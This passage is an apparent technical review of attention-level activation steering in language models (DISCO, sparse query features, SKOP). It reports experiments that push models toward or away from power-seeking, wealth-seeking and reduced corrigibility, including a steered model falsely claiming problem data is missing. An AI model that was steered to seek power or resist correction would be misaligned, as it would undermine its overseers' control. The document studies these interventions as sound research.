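| What they steered | Power ↑ | Corrigible ↑ | Wealth ↑ | TruthfulQA, choice | TruthfulQA, open | Power ↓ | Corrigible ↓ | Wealth ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.62 | 1.56 | 1.56 | 83.5 | 67.5 | 1.62 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| Stream after a layer (CAA) | 2.57 | 2.45 | 2.09 | 84.0 | 79.4 | 1.14 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
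| Selected head outputs (ITI) | 2.27 | 1.87 | 1.87 | 84.0 | 67.5 | 1.29 | 1.66 | 1.16 |
| Stream after attention | 2.20 | 2.33 | 1.96 | 84.3 | 78.6 | 1.18 | 1.19 | 1.08 |
| MLP input | 1.59 | 1.66 | 1.61 | 83.5 | 67.1 | 1.69 | 1.62 | 1.50 |
| MLP output | 2.08 | 2.34 | 1.71 | 80.7 | 79.4 | **1.11** | 1.15 | 1.52 |
| Attention input | 2.61 | 3.03 | 1.94 | 86.0 | **90.5** | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.09 |
| Attention block output | 2.30 | 2.54 | 1.88 | 84.0 | 68.3 | 1.12 | 1.26 | **1.02** |
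| Queries (DISCO-Q) | 1.73 | 2.66 | 1.66 | 86.8 | 75.7 | 1.49 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| Values (DISCO-V) | 2.57 | 3.17 | **2.25** | 86.0 | 82.7 | 1.34 | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| Queries and values (DISCO-QV) | **2.70** | **3.61** | 2.13 | **87.7** | 86.4 | 1.24 | **1.13** | 1.08 |

A DISCO variant had the best result in 13 of the 16 tests, and all three exceptions were on Gemma. Counting the best of three variants each time gives DISCO an advantage, but the joint variant alone beat all seven other methods in 12 tests.

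Some margins are large, such as when promoting corrigibility on Gemma, where the joint variant scored 3.61, 19% higher than the next-best method's 3.03. Others are too small to mean much. On the multiple-choice questions, the joint variant led attention-input steering by 1.7 percentage points on both models, or about four of the 243 test questions.

Attention-input steering is the most informative comparison because it uses the same query and value vectors with a single strength. The joint variant beat it in 14 of the 16 tests and lost only on the open TruthfulQA questions. Part of this advantage could come from choosing heads, which attention-input steering doesn't allow, so Torop and colleagues also tested the joint variant on all heads when promoting corrigibility. It still beat attention-input steering, and restricting it to the most accurate heads improved the score further.

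### How strongly each site can be steered

Separate strengths help because the queries can be steered much more strongly than the values before the text degrades. When Torop and colleagues steered all heads, the limits were similar for the attention input and the values, but three to eight times higher for the queries. (For TruthfulQA, they used the best strength instead of a separate degradation limit.) These strengths are directly comparable because the steering vectors for queries and values come from the same $\Delta z$.

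The limit on reweighting may explain the difference. Once the best-matching token has nearly all the weight, raising the query strength further barely changes the head's output, whereas the value term $\alpha_v v$ keeps growing with $\alpha_v$. If both share a single strength, the values therefore limit how high it can be set, even though the queries could tolerate a much higher one.

The strengths that the researchers chose fit this explanation. To promote power-seeking on Llama, the best strength for steering the attention input was 0.36, which scored 2.91. The joint variant used almost the same strength for the values, 0.35, but 1.75 for the queries, and scored 3.11. For corrigibility, the joint variant used 0.17 for the values and 1.49 for the queries, while steering the attention input used 0.21 for both.

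A steered model can pass the degradation test even if it no longer works normally. The judge looked for broken grammar, answers that made no sense and repetitions of the question, so a fluent answer that ignored a fact in the prompt could pass. Luo and colleagues later found that DISCO-Q greatly lowered accuracy on reasoning and arithmetic.

In this study too, the researchers scored each steered model only on the behaviour they were steering, although they had datasets and scoring rules for power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility. The results therefore show that separate strengths change the target behaviour more effectively, but not whether they change other behaviours less.

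The open TruthfulQA questions come closest to a test of side effects, because they measure truth and informativeness separately. With a prompt to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, only 65% of unsteered Llama's answers were informative. Steering the queries towards truthful answers raised that share to 93% but lowered the share of true answers from 81% to 72%. The combined score still rose, from 46% to 66%, because the model declined fewer questions. On Gemma, query steering also made answers more informative and less true. CAA had the same two effects on both models, so these effects aren't specific to query steering. Value steering on Llama raised both shares, to 97% informative and 85% true.

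### Query-only, value-only and joint steering

Query-only steering was the weakest of the three variants in 12 of the 16 tests. The gap was widest on Gemma. When the goal was to promote power-seeking in that model, steering the queries raised the score only from 1.62 to 1.73, while steering the values raised it to 2.57 and steering both raised it to 2.70. Query-only steering also did worse than CAA in 10 of the 16 tests, so moving a vector from the residual stream to the queries often makes it less effective. Value-only steering did better than CAA in 13 tests and tied in one.

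A head may have nothing suitable to copy if the prompt contains little that expresses the target behaviour. This explanation fits the two multiple-choice tests, which are among the four tests where query-only steering wasn't the weakest. Their prompts contain both the correct and the incorrect answer, and Torop and colleagues suggest that query steering helps by directing attention to the correct one. On Llama, query-only steering reached 84.4%, against 79.0% for value-only steering. On Gemma, the two differed by only 0.8 points, or about two questions. The other two exceptions, suppressing power-seeking and promoting corrigibility on Llama, have no such obvious explanation. The researchers did not directly test which tokens gained attention.

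Residual steering towards refusal also seems to depend more on values than on attention weights. *What Drives Representation Steering?* removed only the constant shift that the steering vector itself adds to the values, which is the kind of change value steering makes, and the steering effect fell by 47%. Holding all attention weights fixed reduced the effect by about 9%.

Torop and colleagues nonetheless found that steering queries and values together beat steering values alone in 13 of the 16 tests. On Gemma, for example, adding query steering raised the corrigibility score from 3.17 to 3.61, even though they steered the values less strongly (0.79 instead of 1.13).

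The joint variant may not have reached its best possible results. For all tests except multiple choice, the researchers tried only ten pairs of query and value strengths, all in the same ratio, which they took from the best strengths for each site alone. The search therefore never included value-only steering. This may be why the joint variant scored 2.13 when promoting wealth-seeking on Gemma, against 2.25 for value-only steering.

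## Optimising sparse features of the queries

A steering vector for the queries can be as entangled as one for the residual stream. Queries are also dense, and because they have only about 128 dimensions, their directions overlap more by chance than directions in the stream do. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas, 2026) therefore trains SAEs on the queries and steers the sparse features.

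### Superposition in queries and heads

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) shows how features can overlap inside one attention head. Lee and colleagues trained a single head to find the token in a list that matched a query on two hidden variables, each with several independent parts. Each part of the query interacted only with the same part of the key when the head had enough dimensions for all the parts, but when it had too few, parts of one variable also interacted with parts of the other. They did not determine how often this happens in real language models.

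The softmax can mask the effect of such overlap. Suppose steering the query raises the score of a perfectly matching key by 5. A key of the same length with a chance overlap of 0.088 then gains 0.44. This multiplies its attention weight by 1.6 relative to a key with no overlap, compared with 148 for the matching key. A token with a matching key therefore gets most of the added attention if the context contains one. Otherwise, attention shifts to tokens whose keys overlap by chance.

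Features can also be spread over several heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained a network with 100,000 sparse features to imitate a layer of an 18-layer model. Each feature could move information through a weighted combination of heads. When they restricted every feature to one head, the network usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and its features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. They describe these results as preliminary. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) also treats some attention behaviours as spread across heads, and replaces the layer with thousands of sparsely active heads to separate those behaviours.

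When each head has its own SAE and a feature is spread over five heads, each SAE is trained on only a fifth of the evidence for that feature and may miss it or mix it with something else.

### Attention scores as pairs of features

A score depends on a query and a key, so a query feature has an effect only through the keys it matches. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split the score accordingly. They use an SAE to write the residual stream at each token as a sum of feature directions $w_k$ with values $a_k$, plus a bias and a reconstruction error. Leaving out normalisation and rotary encoding, the score is then

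$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d'}}\sum_{k,l} a_{ik}\,a_{jl}\,\big(w_k W_Q W_K^\top w_l^\top\big) + \text{terms with a bias or an error}$$

The part in brackets depends only on the model's weights and the SAE. It gives how strongly feature $k$ at the attending token matches feature $l$ at the token it attends to. Doubling a query feature doubles all its terms, including those for keys that the engineer did not consider.

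Anthropic's experiments with Claude 3.5 Haiku show that such features can control behaviour. When asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), the model answers "grand". Kamath and colleagues weakened the features for "opposite" only on the query side of the relevant heads, and the model predicted synonyms of "small" instead. In another test, the model confirmed that bananas are yellow. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one, again only on the query side, changed its answer to "No".

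These were hand-picked cases, and in one the researchers had to change 3–10% of all heads. When they held the attention of the other heads fixed, changing fewer than half as many was enough, which suggests that later heads had been compensating for the changes. The formula also explains attention scores rather than attention weights, which depend on the scores of all the other tokens as well.

An SAE trained on the queries themselves also has to reconstruct variation that has no effect on attention. Much of a query's variation is of this kind, because it only changes scores that the softmax turns into almost zero. *Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary* (2024) avoided this problem on GPT-2 small by training its dictionaries to reproduce attention patterns. For each layer, 2,400 query features and 2,400 key features were enough, and most of them were never active. In a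 brief comparison, dictionaries trained to reconstruct the queries and keys needed about 16,000 features for similar accuracy. The query features were also active much more often than those of a typical residual-stream SAE.

### From prototypes to steered queries

Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas use ordinary reconstruction-trained SAEs. Their method has six steps:

1. Fine-tune the language model on the task for one epoch, then freeze its weights.
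2. Train one SAE for every query head in a middle layer. On Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, each SAE turns a query of 128 numbers into 512 feature values. On Phi-3 Mini, it turns 96 numbers into 256.
3. Run labelled examples of each class through the model and average their sparse codes. The average for class $k$ is its prototype, $c_k$.
4. Let the model answer the new prompt without steering, and encode the queries for the prompt and this first answer as a sparse code $z$.
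5. Change $z$ by gradient ascent until it is clearly closer to the target's prototype than to the others.
6. Decode the result, put the new queries in place of the old ones, and let the model continue from there.

For the fifth step, they turn distances into probabilities with a softmax. With $T$ for the target class and $\eta$ for the step size,

$$P_k = \frac{\exp\big(-\lVert z-c_k\rVert^2\big)}{\sum_m \exp\big(-\lVert z-c_m\rVert^2\big)}, \qquad z \leftarrow z + \eta\,\nabla_z \log P_T$$

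The gradient has a simple form, because $z$ cancels out of it except through the probabilities:

$$\nabla_z \log P_T = 2\sum_k P_k\,(c_T - c_k)$$

Every step therefore adds differences between class averages, with the most weight on the class that the current code resembles most. With only two classes, the direction never changes, and the optimisation only sets the distance. The decoder is linear, so the change to the queries is also a sum of fixed vectors with adaptive strengths. This makes the method closely related to mean-difference steering.

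In a one-dimensional example, two classes have prototypes at 0 and 2, the target is the class at 2, and the step size is 0.5. A code at 0.5 has a target probability of 0.12 and moves by 1.76 in one step, after which the gradient is small enough for the optimisation to stop. A code at 1.8 has a target probability of 0.96 and moves by only 0.08 in its first step. A fixed steering vector would move both codes by the same amount.

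The formula also shows that the update need not be sparse. Each example activates few features, but different examples activate different ones, so their average can have many non-zero values. The gradient changes every feature whose average differs between the classes, and the procedure does not keep the new code sparse or its values positive. The method has no step for removing confounds such as length, even if the SAE represents them with separate features.

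### The earlier version

Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2025) presented the same basic method in *Steered Generation via Gradient Descent on Sparse Features*. They tested it only on the style of feedback about computer programs, mainly with Phi-3 Mini, and compared it with putting examples in the prompt and with optimising the dense queries. The 2026 version adds two tasks, two main models, several established steering methods and the measurements of side effects.

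One result in the earlier version shows that the SAEs' sparse codes lost some of the information about style that the queries contained. The researchers tested how well the codes separated six styles of feedback by assigning each text to the nearest prototype. With 300 examples per prototype, this method classified 46.4% of texts correctly using the dense queries of Phi-3 Mini, but only 37.7% using the sparse codes. A smaller dictionary of 256 features reached 44.6%.

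They also trained SAEs on the residual stream and found no useful steering effect. Their example of steered text is barely grammatical. Since Arad and colleagues, among others, steered successfully with residual-stream features, the failure may be due more to these particular SAEs or settings than to the residual stream itself.

### Locality and equal strength

To show that the queries are a more local site than the stream, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas ran two tests. In the first, they steered at layer 17 with a fixed strength and measured how far the state in each later layer moved, relative to its length:

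$$\delta_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\lVert h_i^{\text{steered}} - h_i\rVert}{\lVert h_i\rVert}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens. The deviation stayed small after query steering and was 10 to 100 times larger after residual steering.

Most of this gap could arise because the two sites work differently. Adding a vector half as long as the state to the residual stream immediately gives a deviation of 0.5, whereas changing a query affects the stream only through reweighted values. The same strength setting therefore doesn't produce an equally strong intervention at both sites, as the much higher limits for queries in the DISCO experiments also suggest.

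Steering the residual stream and steering the queries also work through different parts of the network. Refusal steering in *What Drives Representation Steering?* worked mainly through attention values and MLPs, which a query vector doesn't change directly. A small deviation after query steering may mean that it has less effect overall, including less of the effect the engineer wants.

A fairer comparison holds the effect on the target constant. The second test comes closer to this, because it plots task success and distortion together as the strength increases. Distortion here is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the next-token probabilities without steering, $P_b$, and with steering, $P_s$:

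$$\mathrm{JSD} = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_b\,\Vert\,M) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_s\,\Vert\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P_b+P_s)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With natural logarithms, shifting the probabilities of two tokens from 50:50 to 60:40 gives a JSD of 0.005, and shifting them to 90:10 gives 0.10. Query steering reached a success rate similar to that of residual steering with much less distortion. Stronger residual steering mostly added distortion.

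This is better evidence for the queries than the deviation in later layers. But JSD does not distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones. A method that only replaced false words with true ones would have a positive JSD, and a small JSD could still include a harmful change to one important token.

### Paths through a grid

A program can check the answers in the gridworld task. The model reads a map with walls, a start and a goal, and writes a path as a sequence of cells. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas steered it towards the shortest path, the safest one (touching the fewest wall-adjacent cells) or the longest one that revisits no cell. A path counted as a success only if it broke no rules and matched the best possible value or, for the longest paths, an approximation of it.

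The table shows success on safe paths and the share of outputs that broke a rule, for example by entering a wall, averaged over the three goals. All numbers are percentages.

| Method | Safe, Qwen | Safe, Phi | Safe, Llama | Rule broken, Qwen | Rule broken, Phi | Rule broken, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 3.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 62.9 | 82.1 | 55.2 |
| Residual stream (CAA) | 4.2 | 8.7 | 4.2 | 32.8 | 37.8 | 37.4 |
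| Selected heads (ITI) | 9.2 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 31.8 | 42.9 | 59.0 |
| Sparse query features, fixed direction | 14.2 | 9.6 | 7.9 | 24.2 | 55.5 | 47.6 |
| Dense queries, optimised | 14.8 | 9.4 | 9.3 | 25.0 | 55.1 | 47.5 |
| Sparse query features, optimised | 15.2 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 20.9 | 52.9 | 42.7 |

On Qwen, all three query methods found safe paths more than three times as often as CAA. Optimising SAE features beat dense optimisation there by only 0.4 percentage points, or about 12 of the 3,050 test grids. Across all nine combinations of model and goal, the lead ranged from 0.3 to 1.5 points. A lead this consistent is probably not just chance, but dense optimisation achieved most of the gain over CAA without sparse features.

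The SAE had a clearer effect on rule-breaking, which was lower than with dense optimisation in all nine combinations, by 3.7 points on average. On grids larger than those in training, the SAE also raised Qwen's success on safe paths from 3.1% to 4.7%. CAA reached 2.0% on those safe paths, but it almost matched sparse optimisation on short paths (18.0% against 18.2%).

Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas suggest that query steering tends to move the model from one valid path to another because it changes attention without overwriting the residual stream. The results on Phi and Llama don't support this. Residual steering broke fewer rules than sparse optimisation on both models, for every goal, and on Phi more than half of the sparse method's paths were invalid. CAA's figures are identical on Qwen and Llama for short paths (38.8%) and for safe paths (39.6%), which could be a copying error. The comparison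 also has no row for the fine-tuned models without steering, so it doesn't show whether any method made rule-breaking worse.

Maps of the attention weights show that steering redirected attention. In one example steered towards a long path, the goal's share of the attention to the grid fell from 0.31 to 0.12, and the share going to cells along the top row rose. In an example steered towards a safe path, walls near the route received more attention. The researchers interpret this as the model retrieving the obstacles' positions, but they did not test that explanation.

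### Levels of feedback

The second task uses Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education with six levels of thinking: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. Phi-3 Mini gives feedback on short C++ programs, and steering is meant to move the feedback to a chosen level. GPT-4o and Claude each classified the feedback by level.

Sparse optimisation hit the intended level in 25.4% of cases according to GPT-4o and 27.1% according to Claude, compared with 22.2% and 25.0% for CAA and 21.1% and 21.3% for dense optimisation. The SAE helped more here than on the grids. However, CAA was better at producing analysis, with 46.4% against 31.0% according to GPT-4o.

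DISCO-Q, the fixed query vector of Torop and colleagues, scored 16.5% and 16.7%, but it barely worked as a baseline because its answers had almost the same mix of levels whatever the target. Claude classified 43.6–43.7% of them as "evaluate" for each of the six targets. When the mix never changes, the six hit rates are the six shares of that mix, which add up to 100%, so their average must be 16.7%. The fixed direction in the sparse query space had nearly the same problem. These results may reflect badly chosen steering strengths, and they can't show that optimisation is better than a well-tuned fixed vector.

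The same baseline makes the AxBench scores less impressive. Sparse optimisation had the highest score on five of the six levels, but for "create" it scored 0.764, against 0.756 for DISCO-Q, whose answers barely depended on the target. On those five levels, sparse optimisation beat dense optimisation by 0.002 to 0.067 on a scale that goes up to 2. On the remaining level, "remember", CAA led clearly, with 0.503 against 0.349.

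The researchers also tried adding a penalty for moving far from the original sparse code, which might be expected to limit side effects, but it mostly prevented the steering from working. GPT-4o classified 73–80% of the answers as "evaluate" regardless of the target, which is the usual level for the model being steered.

### TruthfulQA

Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas compared fixed vectors at three sites with optimised queries on TruthfulQA's open-ended questions. The score is again a percentage that combines truth and informativeness.

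| Method | Qwen score | Qwen mean JSD | Llama score | Llama mean JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 67.5 | – | 73.7 | – |
| Selected heads (ITI) | 67.8 | 0.010 | 74.2 | 0.033 |
| Residual stream (CAA) | 69.1 | 0.107 | 75.7 | 0.064 |
| Queries, fixed vector (DISCO-Q) | 70.8 | 0.031 | 78.7 | 0.082 |
| Dense queries, optimised | 74.1 | 0.002 | 79.3 | 0.001 |

The method with the best results uses no SAE, and the comparison includes no method that does. The results therefore support optimising the queries, but they don't show whether sparse features help.

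It also gives mixed evidence on whether to steer the queries or the residual stream. On Qwen, the fixed query vector distorted the next-token probabilities much less than the residual vector did. On Llama, the query vector distorted them more, with a mean JSD of 0.082 against 0.064, but it also improved the score more, by 5.0 points against 2.1. Its distortion per point gained was therefore about half as large.

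The very low JSD of the optimised queries must come from the update rule, since DISCO-Q steers the queries too. The rule barely moves an answer that already resembles the truthful examples, whereas a fixed vector changes every answer equally. Unlike the fixed methods, the rule also uses the model's complete first answer, which has to be generated before steering. On Llama, the mean JSD is about the same as for a shift from 50:50 to 55:45 between two options. A shift this small can still change the whole answer if it changes an early word, which may explain why the score rose by almost 6 points.

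### Drift between prototypes

The most direct test of sparsity compares the SAE, which penalises absolute values (an L1 penalty), with an autoencoder that has an L2 penalty, which makes values small but rarely zero. While steering a path towards one class, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas measured what they call non-target drift, the change in the code's distance to the prototypes of the two other classes, as a share of the starting distance. For short paths on Qwen, this drift was 4.2% with the L1 penalty and 9.0% with the L2 penalty.

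Drift was lower with L1 in all 18 comparisons. The largest difference was a factor of 4.9, at a penalty weight of 0.03. At 0.003, the weight used for the reported steering results, the factor ranged from 1.2 to 2.5.

Lower drift does not necessarily mean fewer side effects, partly because the method rewards drift. It raises the target's probability by moving towards the target's prototype and away from the others, and moving away counts as drift. The three classes are also alternatives for the same path, rather than separate behaviours that should stay unchanged, so a change in one naturally affects the others.

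The scale of the two spaces also affects drift. Moving a code by 1 unit can change its distances to the prototypes by at most 10% if it is 10 units from each of them, but by up to 50% if it is 2 units away. Sparse codes could be far from their class averages because each text activates its own few features. Drift would then be low even if steering changed the model's behaviour just as much.

In the 2025 version, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas compared the two penalties by steering feedback from "remember" to "analyse". Few of the answers produced with the L2 autoencoder reached the intended level, and more did with the L1 autoencoder. This is evidence only about the target behaviour. Neither version tested whether steering the queries towards one behaviour changed unrelated ones, a test that Ong and colleagues ran on the residual stream.

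## How query steering can pull attention away from needed tokens

Steering a head's queries gives some tokens more attention, and because the attention weights sum to one, other tokens get less. Luo and colleagues call this shift attention rerouting. They argue that it takes attention from some tokens that hold information the model needs, and that this is a main reason query steering lowers utility, meaning performance on ordinary tasks such as arithmetic.

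### Focus tokens and tail tokens

For each head and each step of the text, Luo and colleagues define the focus tokens as the smallest set that receives at least 80% of the attention without steering. All other tokens are tail tokens. If $F$ is the set of focus tokens, the change in focus mass is

$$\Delta M = \sum_{j\in F}\tilde A_{ij} - \sum_{j\in F} A_{ij}$$

In the three-token example from the section on queries, keys and values, the attention weights before steering were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The first token has less than 80% of the attention, so the focus tokens are the first two, which together have 0.91. Steering raised the third token's score by 2, which reduced their combined share to 0.58, so $\Delta M$ is −0.33.

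Steering changes the focus mass only by changing the scores of focus tokens relative to those of tail tokens. In the example, it lowers both focus tokens' scores by 2 relative to the tail token's, which divides the odds $M/(1-M)$ by $e^2$, from 10.1 to 1.4. If the gaps change by different amounts, the log odds change by a weighted average of those changes.

On ordinary tasks, attention concentrates on few tokens. In contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 received 80% of it. When Luo and colleagues steered towards power-seeking at strength 4, the focus mass for a single head at a single step fell by at least 0.10 in 31% of cases and by at least 0.25 in 10%. Stronger steering caused larger losses.

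A token with a lot of attention isn't always one the model needs. Many heads attend mostly to the first token of a text when they have nothing useful to copy. When such a head loses focus mass, it starts copying from tokens it would normally ignore, which could also do harm.

### Why blocking all rerouting fails

The obvious remedy is to prevent steering from changing attention at all. This requires the steering vector $q$ to have the same product with every key:

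$$q\cdot(K_j - \bar K) = 0 \quad\text{for every token } j$$

where $\bar K$ is the average key. But query steering acts only through the attention weights, so a vector that meets this condition exactly has no effect on the model.

Luo and colleagues also tried an approximate version, in which they removed from the steering vector the main directions along which keys vary on ordinary tasks. Removing directions that account for only 20% of the variance restored most of the utility but also eliminated most of the steering towards truthfulness. Steering and ordinary tasks seem to depend on many of the same differences between keys.

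### How SKOP chooses what to remove

Steering via key-orthogonal projections (SKOP) therefore blocks only attention shifts between focus tokens and tail tokens. Steering can still move attention among focus tokens or among tail tokens.

SKOP first needs examples of normal attention. Luo and colleagues run the unsteered model on 4,000 examples of arithmetic, instructions, physical common sense and reading comprehension, and record the keys of focus and tail tokens in every head. For a focus token $a$ and a tail token $b$, steering changes the gap between their scores by $\alpha\,q\cdot(K_a-K_b)/\sqrt{d'}$. The average squared change is

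$$\frac{\alpha^2}{d'}\,q^\top\Sigma\,q, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[(K_a-K_b)(K_a-K_b)^\top\big]$$

This has the same form as Nguyen and colleagues' measure of collateral damage in the residual stream, with key differences in place of features. $\Sigma$ is a second-moment matrix, so it keeps the average key difference instead of subtracting it. That average is one of the main directions along which steering can move attention between the two groups.

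The eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which steering disturbs the gaps most. SKOP takes just enough of them to cover 90% of the sum of all eigenvalues, puts them in a matrix $U$, and projects them out:

$$\tilde q = (I - UU^\top)\,q$$

A head with two dimensions shows the effect. Let the keys of the three tokens be $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(-2,0)$, and leave out the division by $\sqrt{d'}$. The differences between the focus keys and the tail key are $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, which gives

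$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first axis covers 90% of the total, so SKOP removes the steering vector's component along it. The steering vector $(-\tfrac23, 1)$ changes the three scores by +1, −1 and +2, apart from a constant that the softmax cancels, and the focus mass falls from 0.91 to 0.74. The projection leaves $(0,1)$, which changes the scores by +1, −1 and 0. Attention still moves from the second token to the first, but the focus mass rises to 0.95. SKOP would remove all of a steering vector of $(-\tfrac23, 0)$, which only favours the tail token.

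Most heads hardly need this correction. Luo and colleagues rank them by a risk score, the disturbance per unit of steering:

$$R = \frac{q^\top\Sigma\,q}{\lVert q\rVert^2}$$

The score is close to zero for most heads and much higher for a small minority. SKOP projects the vectors of the top 20% of heads and steers the rest with their original vectors.

### Utility at each intervention site

Luo and colleagues compared SKOP with other steering methods on Llama 3.1 8B. For each method and behaviour, they chose the strength that gave the best steering score, then tested utility at that strength. Of the utility benchmarks, IFBench tests whether the model follows exact instructions, such as word counts, ARC-Challenge contains science questions, HellaSwag tests common sense, and GSM8K contains arithmetic word problems. The utility figures are percentages averaged over the four steering vectors.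 For steering scores, they used the open version of TruthfulQA, scored as before, and a judge model scored the other three behaviours from 1 to 4.

| What they steered | Power | Corrigible | Wealth | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | ARC | HellaSwag | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.83 | 1.94 | 1.71 | 46.1 | 75.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 26.2 |
| Residual stream (CAA) | 2.49 | 2.79 | 2.10 | 76.8 | 14.0 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 14.5 |
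| Residual stream, only on matching inputs (CAST) | 2.04 | 2.28 | 1.92 | 58.2 | 41.8 | 40.5 | 55.0 | 18.2 |
| Normalised states, by rotation (Angular Steering) | 2.13 | 2.18 | 2.04 | 56.9 | 60.5 | 59.2 | 59.7 | 19.5 |
| Attention input | 2.91 | 3.01 | 2.25 | 81.6 | 10.2 | 15.8 | 35.5 | 6.0 |
| Head outputs, fixed vector (ITI) | 2.59 | 2.60 | 2.14 | 66.8 | 20.6 | 29.1 | 45.2 | 10.5 |
| Head outputs, adapted to the input (SADI) | 2.58 | 2.49 | 2.21 | 75.9 | 58.6 | 48.8 | 58.8 | 15.5 |
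| Queries (DISCO-Q) | 2.55 | 3.22 | 2.06 | 66.1 | 22.5 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 11.5 |
| Queries with SKOP | 2.51 | 3.19 | 2.10 | 65.9 | 66.6 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 25.0 |

Steering the queries instead of the residual stream did little to protect utility. Arithmetic accuracy fell from 75.2% to 14.0% with residual steering and to 22.5% with query steering. With SKOP it was 66.6%, and the steering scores were almost the same as for ordinary query steering. The arithmetic test used 100 problems, so each figure is uncertain by roughly nine points. The exact loss under SKOP is therefore uncertain, but the other two methods clearly caused much larger losses.

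The intervention site also matters less than how a method applies the change. ITI and SADI both steer head outputs and reached nearly the same power-seeking score, but arithmetic accuracy was 20.6% with ITI and 58.6% with SADI. SADI steered better than SKOP on every behaviour except corrigibility, but it lost more utility on all four tests. Fine-tuning can cause such losses too, as LoRA lowered arithmetic accuracy to 29.0%.

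On Gemma 2 9B, arithmetic accuracy fell from 79.0% to 16.8% with residual steering, 20.4% with query steering and 66.4% with SKOP. A separate test on that model used the power-seeking vector and varied the number of directions SKOP removes per head. Removing two directions raised average utility from 12.6% to 43.6% and left a steering score of 2.49. Removing 44, the standard setting, raised utility to 50.0% but lowered the steering score to 2.25. An engineer who cares mainly about steering might therefore prefer to remove far fewer than 44.

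GSM8K also supplied a quarter of the examples used to determine what SKOP protects. Including GSM8K probably helps, but it isn't essential. Average utility on Llama was 26.6% with ordinary query steering, 55.5% with SKOP using the mixed examples, and 42.7% to 52.4% with SKOP using examples from only one of the four sources.

These experiments measure utility but don't test whether steering changes other concepts. Like Torop and colleagues, Luo and colleagues judged each steered model only on its own target behaviour. SKOP has no step that separates one concept from another, so if a query vector for power-seeking also promotes wealth-seeking by moving attention among the focus tokens, SKOP does not remove that effect.

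### Facts that the steered model ignores

One GSM8K problem is to find how much Ashley should pay for a \$15 pizza delivery with a tip of one fifth. The unsteered model answered \$18. With its queries steered towards power-seeking, it replied that it couldn't solve the problem because the cost of the pizza wasn't given. With SKOP, it answered \$18 and added that precise payments help to build influence and wealth.

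To see how common this failure is, Luo and colleagues steered the model at strength 5 on 100 problems:

| | Correct answers | Wrongly says information is missing | Power-seeking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 75% | 0% | 1.15 |
| Query steering | 53% | 11% | 2.50 |
| Query steering with SKOP | 70% | 1% | 2.43 |

This comparison is fairer than the previous one because both methods used the same strength and made the answers almost equally power-seeking. Claims of missing information can explain at most half of the 22-point loss under ordinary query steering, so the model must also have made other mistakes.

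A simple failure to read the prompt would not explain some of these claims. In a problem about two cars, the steered model repeated that the faster one travels at 60 miles per hour, used this to calculate the slower car's speed, and then wrote that the faster car's speed was unknown. The model had used the number at one step, but it was apparently unavailable at a later one. This would be consistent with attention shifting between steps, but Luo and colleagues did not trace the attention in these answers.

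In other experiments, they tested the explanation more directly by keeping the strength at 4 and varying which heads they steered and how. Utility is the average of the HellaSwag and GSM8K scores.

| What they steered | TruthfulQA | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.1 | 72.9 |
| All heads | 65.6 | 29.3 |
| Only the riskiest 20% of heads | 54.5 | 43.8 |
| Only the other 80% | 58.2 | 56.6 |
| All heads, with shorter vectors in the riskiest 20% | 64.5 | 36.4 |
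| All heads, with SKOP | 64.1 | 62.6 |

The last two rows show that the direction SKOP removes matters for utility. The projection also shortens the vectors, which might preserve utility simply by weakening the steering. But when Luo and colleagues shortened the original vectors to the same length without changing their direction, utility was 26 points lower than with SKOP.

They also steered the riskiest heads with each part of the vector separately. The part that SKOP keeps produced 88% of the full vector's gain on TruthfulQA and 21% of its loss in utility. The part that SKOP removes produced 20% of the gain and 63% of the loss. When they scaled the removed part up to the length of the kept part, it steered almost as well, but utility fell to 28.2. Rerouting attention from focus to tail tokens can thus contribute to steering, but with a much larger loss of utility.

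Luo and colleagues suspect that SKOP's remaining effect comes mainly from shifts among the focus tokens, but they did not test this separately. One way to test such claims is to copy attention weights from one run into another. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) does this for looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times, on tasks that require following links in a graph. One model, Ouro, solved none of 256 problems without steering, 251 with steering, and 248 with only the attention weights copied from the steered run. A second model's accuracy was 39.2% without steering, 99.7% with steering, and only 61.6% with the copied weights.

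So attention weights can account for almost all of a steering effect or only part of it. *What Drives Representation Steering?* held them fixed and found that they accounted for very little of the effect of refusal vectors in the residual stream. Rerouting attention may therefore explain much less of the utility loss under residual steering, where changes to values, MLPs and normalisation can also reduce utility. Luo and colleagues leave residual steering to future work.

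### Long contexts

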